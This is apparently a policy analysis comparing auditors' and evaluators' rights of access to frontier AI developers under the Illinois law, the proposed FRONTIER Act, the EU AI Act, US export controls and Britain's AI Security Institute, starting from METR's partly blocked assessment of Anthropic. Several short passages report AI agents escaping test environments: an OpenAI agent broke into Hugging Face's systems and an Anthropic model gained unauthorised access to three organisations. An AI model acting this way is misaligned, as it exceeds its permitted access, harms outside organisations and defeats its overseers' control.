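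A developer that wanted to end METR's access could also cite security as a plausible reason. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but even some developers with no wish to end its access might reasonably ask for better security first.

Anthropic has already withdrawn part of what it offered. The November assessment was going to include a check on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could tell readers that this had happened, but it had no right to the data and could not finish the check without Anthropic.

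## Access clauses in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) will require the large frontier developers it covers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor the files it needs. METR lacked this kind of access right at Anthropic. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), would create similar rights nationwide. Section 4 would require an annual compliance audit, and Section 5 would add a continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department would license.

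### What each auditor has to judge

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor could therefore compare a company's public claims with its private documents, as METR did with Anthropic's August Risk Report.

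The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act is narrower because the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. A company that had promised little could therefore pass easily. To partly correct for this, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. In Illinois, a framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but the developer largely decides how strict to be.

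An IVO would have a much harder job than a compliance auditor. It would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both texts define catastrophic risk as a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. No accepted method exists for weighing such a risk against benefits like faster medical research, so two competent IVOs might disagree. An IVO would also need more evidence, because it has to know both whether the company installed a safeguard and whether the safeguard works.

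| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit (section 4) | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (section 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same training threshold; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Same training threshold; over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
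| What the auditor may see | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary, in good time | The same, unredacted and on request, for assessments and continuing monitoring |
| What security conditions the developer may set | Limits on note-taking, copying, keeping or removing material; on-site reading; confidentiality | The same | Reasonable conditions, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
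| Who in government sees the unredacted report | Nobody, as of right | Apparently the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary; the US Attorney General on request; state attorneys general unclear |
| Who settles disputes | No named official; the state attorney general can sue | No named official; federal or participating state attorneys general can sue | The Under Secretary for redactions; a court for refusals of access |
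| Penalty for refusing access | Not listed separately; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to have the required audit | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order to comply | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order to comply |

The coverage rules would leave some companies under only one law. A laboratory that trains a large enough model after spending $1 billion on AI in three years and earning $60 million would face the federal compliance audit but not the Illinois one. A company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would face only the Illinois audit. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods let smaller firms build equally dangerous models.

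### Materials, people and systems

The Illinois Act's access clause does not mention staff or computer systems. A company could hand over its test results but refuse to let the auditor question the engineers who ran the tests or try the safeguards on a working model. The auditor could reply that the Act also requires it to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and that it cannot do so from documents alone. This is a good argument, but the auditor might be reluctant to press it because the company pays its fee.

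Both access clauses in the FRONTIER Act name staff and systems and require "timely" access. Timeliness matters because delays like those GAO faced at the Defense Department could last longer than an annual audit. But the bill sets no deadline in days, so a developer and its auditor could still disagree about what is timely.

All three clauses limit access to what is "reasonably necessary", and none appoints anyone to decide what that covers. The developer will usually decide first because it holds the files, as the European Central Bank did with its board minutes. A developer might argue that someone checking whether it ran a test does not need access to the tested model. An IVO should face this argument less often, since nearly anything that affects catastrophic risk is relevant to whether the safeguards are adequate.

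### Security conditions

Under the Illinois law, a developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The law's examples include bans on copying documents and taking notes. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provisions use almost identical wording.

Reading sensitive files on site is a sensible compromise, and the EU's auditors accepted it for bank files. But the Illinois clause does not require restrictions to be reasonable, so a developer could try to apply every restriction to every document. An auditor who could not take notes would have to rely largely on memory to write the "detailed assessment" of internal controls that the Act requires.

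It would also be hard to check that auditor's work later. An overseer like the PCAOB would need the work papers, but an Illinois developer can forbid its auditor to keep any of the material. The Illinois law requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but it does not require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would require both the developer and the IVO to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years.

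Section 5 also has a much stricter test for security conditions, which must be "narrowly tailored." American lawyers use this term for a restriction that goes little further than its purpose requires. A developer could probably justify requiring an IVO to read details of its training methods on site, but would struggle to defend a ban on note-taking that covered every file. The European Central Bank bore a similar burden after it lost the OLAF case.

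The test may be too narrow because it mentions trade secrets and confidential business information but not cybersecurity, public safety or national security, all of which appear in section 4. A method for defeating a model's safeguards, or detailed results from a biological weapons test, might be dangerous without having much commercial value. A developer would have less clear authority to control how an IVO handled that material than to protect a training technique.

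An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. The Illinois Act does not explicitly require this. Its auditor must describe the information it reviewed and follow generally accepted standards. One such set of standards, GAO's Yellow Book, calls for disclosure of significant constraints. But the Act does not specify which standards apply to an audit of an AI company, and if the list of documents reviewed is vague, readers might not be able to tell what was missing.

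The IVO would also have a business reason to disclose gaps. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. An IVO that signed a favourable report on thin evidence would therefore risk losing its licence. However, the bill would weaken this incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Injured people and the families of those who died could sue only for wilful misconduct.

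Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In a compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules do not stop a developer from hiring a more accommodating auditor the following year.

### Who reads the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the Illinois audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact the version they see.

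The developer may remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act does not assign any official to check whether the description is true. It exempts any unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through litigation or with a company's consent.

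The attorney general might sue over excessive redactions by arguing that the developer had failed to publish a "compliant document". The attorney general would first need some reason to suspect that the redactions were excessive, without having read the redacted passages. METR's readers were in much the same position with Anthropic's redactions.

The FRONTIER Act is unclear about which version of a compliance audit report the Under Secretary receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to a redacted report on request. Another requires a developer that redacts any publication under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If both clauses apply, the Under Secretary gets the full report automatically, while the Attorney General and the states get the redacted one.

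Section 5 provides much more access. The IVO would submit its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove an awkward finding before the government saw it. It would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order extra reports, for example after a serious incident. The US Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials.

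The FRONTIER Act is less clear about what state attorneys general would receive. One clause lets those who opt in get the IVO's reports and doesn't mention redactions. A later clause gives only federal officials access to unredacted materials, and another requires developers to send participating states the redacted version. The Under Secretary would write the opt-in rules and could settle the question in them.

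### Reviewing redactions

The public version of an IVO's report may leave out information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general who considers a redaction too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified.

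Under the bill, the review may but need not include in camera inspection, in which the Under Secretary reads the disputed passages privately before ruling. It is hard to see how anyone could judge a redaction properly without reading what it covers. The IVO would already have submitted the full report, so the Under Secretary would have no practical reason to skip this step.

This would be a considerable improvement on the Anthropic case, in which the company alone decided what to remove. An outside official could have read the evidence redacted from METR's work and ruled on whether each redaction was necessary. The public might not have seen much more of that evidence, because details that help rivals speed up their research could well qualify as trade secrets. But readers would have known that someone other than Anthropic had checked the redactions.

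The IVO cannot request a review of redactions, although it knows better than anyone else outside the company which passages matter. Journalists and the public cannot request one either, and the bill exempts IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. The bill also doesn't specify what happens after the Under Secretary finds a redaction excessive. The obvious remedy is a lawsuit, because publishing a report with improper redactions would violate the disclosure clause and could lead to daily fines.

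The review also covers only the published report. If a developer refuses to give the IVO a file, the Under Secretary has no power under this procedure to inspect it and decide whether the IVO should have it.

### What a refusal would cost

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The listed violations include failing to publish required documents, failing to report a serious incident, breaking the company's own framework and failing to have the required audit, but not refusing the auditor access.

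The state could argue that an audit done without the necessary files does not meet the law's requirement. The argument is persuasive because the access right appears in the same subsection as the audit duty. It would be weaker if the developer had hired a qualified auditor and supplied most of the evidence but withheld a few important files. The attorney general would then have to persuade a court that those files were necessary.

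Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act does not expressly provide for a court order giving the auditor access to the files. It also gives the auditor no procedure for reporting a refusal. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A much larger developer might rather pay it than show an auditor its most valuable research.

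The Act also has a small daily fine that is unrelated to audits. From January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The fine is $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information in it.

Under both sections of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withheld access could owe up to $1 million a day. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would help the auditor more than a fine because the auditor would get the files. An IVO could refer a refusal to federal and participating state attorneys general.

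The penalties in section 5 appear to contain a drafting mistake. The list of clauses that a developer can be fined for breaking includes the state opt-in, which imposes no duty on developers. The list omits the clause requiring developers to show federal officials the unredacted report and supporting materials. The Attorney General could still seek a court order to enforce that clause, but apparently not a fine.

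The bill's most severe power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who broke the order could be fined up to $10 million a day. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but refusing the IVO access would not itself justify a suspension. In the Chinese audit dispute, by contrast, obstructing inspectors was enough to start the countdown to a trading ban.

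### When a federal audit counts in Illinois

Illinois has a rule to prevent duplicate audits. Under section 17, the state's emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow instead of the Illinois requirements. This is deemed compliance: meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state one. To qualify, the federal document must:

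- have standards for reporting serious incidents that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
- require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

A developer that wants to use the rule must declare its intent to the agency. It then satisfies the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and breaking the federal standard violates Illinois law.

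Section 17 allows a form of the argument that oversight already happens through another channel, but only after the state has checked that the other channel is equivalent. The CIA offered no such test when it made this argument against GAO. But the Illinois test is mostly a comparison of the laws' texts, so a strong federal law could satisfy it even if federal officials rarely enforced that law.

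Illinois could also lose information. The federal standard need not require developers to report incidents to the state. A developer that met all its Illinois obligations by complying with federal law would apparently no longer have to send the state even the redacted audit report. Illinois could still treat a federal violation as a violation of its own law, but section 25, which sets the main penalties, does not list that violation, so it is uncertain what the attorney general could collect for it.

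The reference to guidance documents is unusual because federal guidance is often not legally binding. If Illinois designated such a document, it would become legally binding in Illinois on any developer that chose to rely on it. The voluntary White House accord would be a poor candidate for designation because it does not specify what an auditor may see.

The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify if Congress passed it. It has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and counts more events as serious. In Illinois, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury or if another part of the definition applies. The federal bill has no such condition, so an episode like the OpenAI agents' escape into Hugging Face's systems would probably be reportable. But the federal compliance audit is narrower than the Illinois one, and the agency would have to decide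 whether that difference was substantial.

Section 17 recognises only federal standards, so a developer could not satisfy Illinois with an audit done for California or a foreign regulator. However, the Act does not prevent one auditor from doing the work for several jurisdictions at once.

### Federal preemption

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Illinois might not get to make that decision. Section 9 would preempt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. The audit provision explicitly covers requirements to give someone access to models, training data, source code or evaluation results.

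The effect on Illinois depends largely on what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, the Illinois audit requirement could survive, because the legislature has already enacted it. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, Illinois could not enforce the parts of its audit requirement that go further. The bill would bar states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and its sponsors want a single standard. Both facts suggest that the bill would cover existing laws, but the first reading is still plausible.

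The bill's timing could leave a gap in audits. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would not have to hire a compliance auditor for another year. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and courts read section 9 broadly, Illinois could not enforce its first audits in January 2028, and the federal audits might not begin until mid-2028.

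IVO assessments could take longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and a very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for new clients. The duty to hire an IVO would not begin if no organisation qualified or the department was slow. Section 9 would still restrict the states in the meantime, which could create a gap like the EU's audit gap in banking supervision.

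Congress would ask GAO to report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many there are and whether they are independent of the AI industry. Those reports could reveal delays or a shortage of qualified auditors. But the bill gives GAO no right to see an IVO's files or a developer's records, so its information about IVOs' independence might depend on what IVOs and developers are willing to disclose.

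In return, a state attorney general who opted in could sue developers under the federal law for daily fines and a court order. These remedies are stronger than those in Illinois's own Act, and the IVO would examine questions that the Illinois auditor does not. But the US Attorney General could take over by suing, which would block new state suits against the same developer over the same violations and pause any already under way.

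Section 9 would also leave states free to pass general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems. A state might therefore require an outside audit of any developer that wants to sell to its government. A company willing to lose that business could avoid the audit, but the requirement could preserve some of the state's bargaining power.

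### One audit or several

The preemption clause began in a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026. The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill, and IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, thought the timing was probably no coincidence. Illinois was responding to transparency laws in California and New York.

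The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). One safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The sponsors then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that focuses on the largest developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill preempts state laws on fewer subjects than the draft, but with no end date.

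The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations" and give developers clear rules. There is a practical case for this, since few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer and each additional auditor who reads its files could leak them. If ten states each required a separate audit with slightly different terms, companies would have to reconcile the reports, which would leave them less time to fix problems.

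OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory audits. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced this at a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had backed state AI legislation before, but had never supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. A developer can want an audit and still prefer to have only one. OpenAI's support for parts of the bill does not establish that it accepts the access clause or the fines as written.

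Illinois legislators also wanted to avoid duplication. They wrote section 17 for that purpose and forbade the state's cities to regulate frontier models.

Section 17 weakens the case for preemption, at least for Illinois. A developer covered by both laws could avoid a second audit by declaring that it will follow the federal one. Preemption would also protect developers from second audits in states without such a rule, but it would stop a state from stepping in if the federal system proved weak. Congress could get most of the savings by requiring states to accept an equivalent federal audit once such audits have begun.

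How useful this backup is depends on whether federal officials would use their powers. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, set the minimum standards and rule on redactions, so if it wanted to help the industry, it could weaken the system at several points without changing the law. Participating state attorneys general could resist in court, but only by enforcing standards that federal officials had written. That is still a larger role than Congress left the states in the telephone-records dispute.

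Two bills proposed in California in 2025 might avoid a conflict with section 9. As first introduced, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered developers voluntary certification of their AI models by state-approved private bodies, which would help them defend against lawsuits over harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither bill gave an auditor a right to enter an unwilling company, so a state could argue that they imposed no obligation on developers for section 9 to displace.

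The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached the floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its first audits.

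## American, European and British claims on the same models

An audit under Illinois law or the federal FRONTIER Act would not relieve a developer of its duties in Europe. An American company that sells its models there must also answer to the European Commission, and it may have agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute test them. The US government can stop foreigners from using the models, but it has no general right to inspect them.

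| | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission | Federal agencies, under an unpublished framework | The AI Security Institute |
| What they can see | Documents, information and the model itself, including its source code and weights | New models, for up to 30 days before release | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
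| Is access compulsory? | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | No | No |
| What a refusal can cost | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty in the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls against a developer | No legal penalty |

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large enough to affect the EU as a whole. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

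*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online guide to the EU AI Act, allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers must already keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each request. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

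Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the AI Office's power to request documents the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable information. The company under investigation supplies those documents, but the Act also lets officials test the model themselves. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

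Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but left unclear how deep the access could go. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, resolved most of that uncertainty. The European Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

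This is much more specific than the "reasonably necessary" clauses in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The access must still be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but the Commission initially decides what is appropriate and sets a deadline in its request. A provider that disagrees can go to court.

Article 92 gives the AI Office no express right to interview engineers, although the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to the provider's model. If a company had withheld a bad test result, evaluators might reproduce the result without learning who had withheld it or why.

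### Who does the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, either from a scientific panel of 60 specialists, which it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), or through an open call. The provider does not choose these experts, whereas in Illinois it chooses its own auditors.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could count against many of the people with experience of evaluating frontier models, because they gained it under agreements with the developers. METR, for example, has worked with several developers. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission could still appoint an evaluator like METR if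 it thought the experience outweighed the conflict.

Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission does not need their approval. It may end an appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information or if a provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

The AI Office will probably need outside help. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, so a unit of that size could manage a few deep evaluations at a time but could not watch every developer closely.

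### Fines, market bans and the 2026 amendments

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

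The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Refusing access would breach Article 92 but might not by itself establish urgency. Exclusion from the market is therefore a less automatic consequence than under the American trading ban that opened audit files in China.

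The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where those discussions are not enough.

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in employment, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

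The more important change for frontier developers is the AI Office's expanded role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main amendments. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot. The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) on EUR-Lex, the AI Office gets the powers of a national market regulator over those systems, including on-site inspections, subject to limits. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model could therefore have its offices inspected, even though Article 92 provides only for access to the model.

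This also means a developer deals with fewer European regulators. A national authority worried about such a chatbot can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Congress would need to create a similar arrangement across 50 states to give developers the single overseer that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want.

### Confidentiality and national security

A developer cannot refuse a Commission request on the ground that it would reveal trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, but this duty governs how the Commission handles material once it has it. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts must meet comparable conditions. The Court of Justice took the same approach to the European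 Central Bank's secrets in the OLAF case.

In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and describe what it has redacted. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It can also overrule a claim after giving the company a week to object. Anthropic, by contrast, made the final decision on what METR could publish. But the Commission's rules mainly govern who may read its file, and Article 92 does not require it to publish an evaluation, so the public might learn less from a compulsory European evaluation than from METR's redacted report.

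Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them.

Because of the word "exclusively", a system that a developer built only for the US armed forces would fall outside the Act, but a developer could not remove a public chatbot from the Commission's authority by also selling it to the Pentagon. The first part protects only EU member states, so it gives the US government no veto over a European request.

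The US government could still stop the material from leaving the country. Suppose an American agency ran classified tests on a model sold to the public in Europe. The AI Act covers the model, and the Commission could ask the developer for the results as evidence of risk, but American secrecy law could make it a crime to hand them over. The Chinese audit firms faced much the same conflict when American inspectors asked for their files.

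### The first requests, and whether they reach testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered security, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the recipients.

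OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received formal requests from the AI Office, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was investigating both companies after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, both during tests. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. If the answers to its formal requests are also insufficient, it can evaluate the models under Article 92.

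The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider puts it on the market, which may limit the Commission's oversight. Constantin reports that some lawyers say this puts testing out of reach. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also cites legal experts who question how far the Commission's powers extend. The gap would be serious, because a model can do damage during a test that its developer never meant outsiders to notice, and Google has since reported a similar incident with a Gemini model.

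The Commission could reasonably reply that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it should not cover later tests of a released model. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although an agent's accidental escape from a simulated environment does not clearly count as such testing. More importantly, the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which would make little sense if nothing before release fell under the Act.

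These arguments are strong enough to justify asking a company how it contains its models, but they are weaker grounds for demanding to examine a model it never released. A court may have to decide whether such a demand is allowed. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, so it evidently thought the Act might apply or did not want to risk failing to report.

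### What Washington can ask for and what it can stop

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Under the framework, developers can give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. The order states that it is not intended to require developers to obtain a licence or official approval.

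The American government has a weaker formal right of access to American models than the European Commission has. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Mythos 5.

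Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare's October article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

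That description is fair about the pressure on developers. A developer that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market will think carefully before declining a request for early access. But a licensing law would normally specify what a company must submit, how long the decision may take and where the company can appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

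The secrecy is a problem for foreign regulators as well as Americans. EU and British officials cannot look up whether the framework limits what a developer may tell them about federal test results, or whether a developer needs permission to show them a model that the US government is still examining. The developer would be their only source, and it might have its own reasons to describe the limits as strict.

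Export controls could also prevent the kind of supervised reading that the EU's auditors accepted at the European Central Bank. American export law can treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If the US government had restricted a model's code or weights, the Commission's experts might need an American licence to look at them, even in a reading room provided by the developer in California.

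The Commission's main threat, excluding a model from the EU market, would be weak in such a case. It works because developers want to sell in Europe, but when the Commerce Department acted in June, European users were among those who lost access, so for those weeks the EU had no sales to block. The Commission could still impose a fine, but only if the refusal was intentional or negligent, and a company that had obeyed its own government's order would have a reasonable defence. The Commission could answer, as an American judge told the Chinese audit firms, that the company had entered the market knowing it might be unable to comply.

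### Britain's access by agreement

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government but has no statutory right to access a developer's models. It negotiates access, as METR does, but can offer developers things METR cannot, such as advice from people who know about classified threats.

The UK's AI Security Institute has had more access to frontier models than many regulators with formal powers have ever had. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In September 2025 both companies said they had let the institute attack their safeguards against misuse, and had given it access to unreleased protections and to versions of their models without the usual restrictions.

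Those examples predate the June 2026 export order and the vetted release of GPT-5.6, so they do not show that the arrangement would survive an American restriction. Consent from Anthropic or OpenAI is enough only while the companies are free to give it. The institute would have no British law to cite against an American order, and a developer could let the arrangement lapse without breaking any rule.

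### A three-month wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for access to one of the models that Washington restricted. Mythos 5 went to a limited number of approved partners in June. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before August, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. An EU spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months.

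The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not explain the wait. The export order can directly account for less than three weeks of it, since Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The order may have made the company more cautious afterwards, or the company may have needed official approval for foreign users. It is equally possible that the two sides were negotiating over security and confidentiality, or that Anthropic put other partners first. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so American policy did not prevent every such arrangement.

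ENISA requested access as an invited tester. It does not supervise AI developers, and the Commission's right to demand access to a model did not take effect until August. Virkkunen had said beforehand that access would then become mandatory "where necessary", which may have helped the negotiations. The cause of the documented delay has not been established, so the episode is weak evidence that export controls keep foreign evaluators out. It also does not show what would happen if the Commission made a formal demand and Washington objected.

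### How the EU handles overlapping authorities

The EU's Court of Justice has settled how one authority should act when its case depends on a law that another authority enforces. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook's owner to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without their voluntary consent. It considered the practice an abuse of Facebook's dominant position, partly because it thought the company was violating the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. But the company's lead data-protection regulator was in Ireland.

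The company, now called Meta, challenged the order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether a competition authority could rule on data protection at all. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the judges held that it could, where this was necessary to establish the abuse. But the EU treaty obliges national authorities to cooperate sincerely, and from that general duty the judges derived a procedure:

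- The competition authority must check whether a data-protection regulator or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
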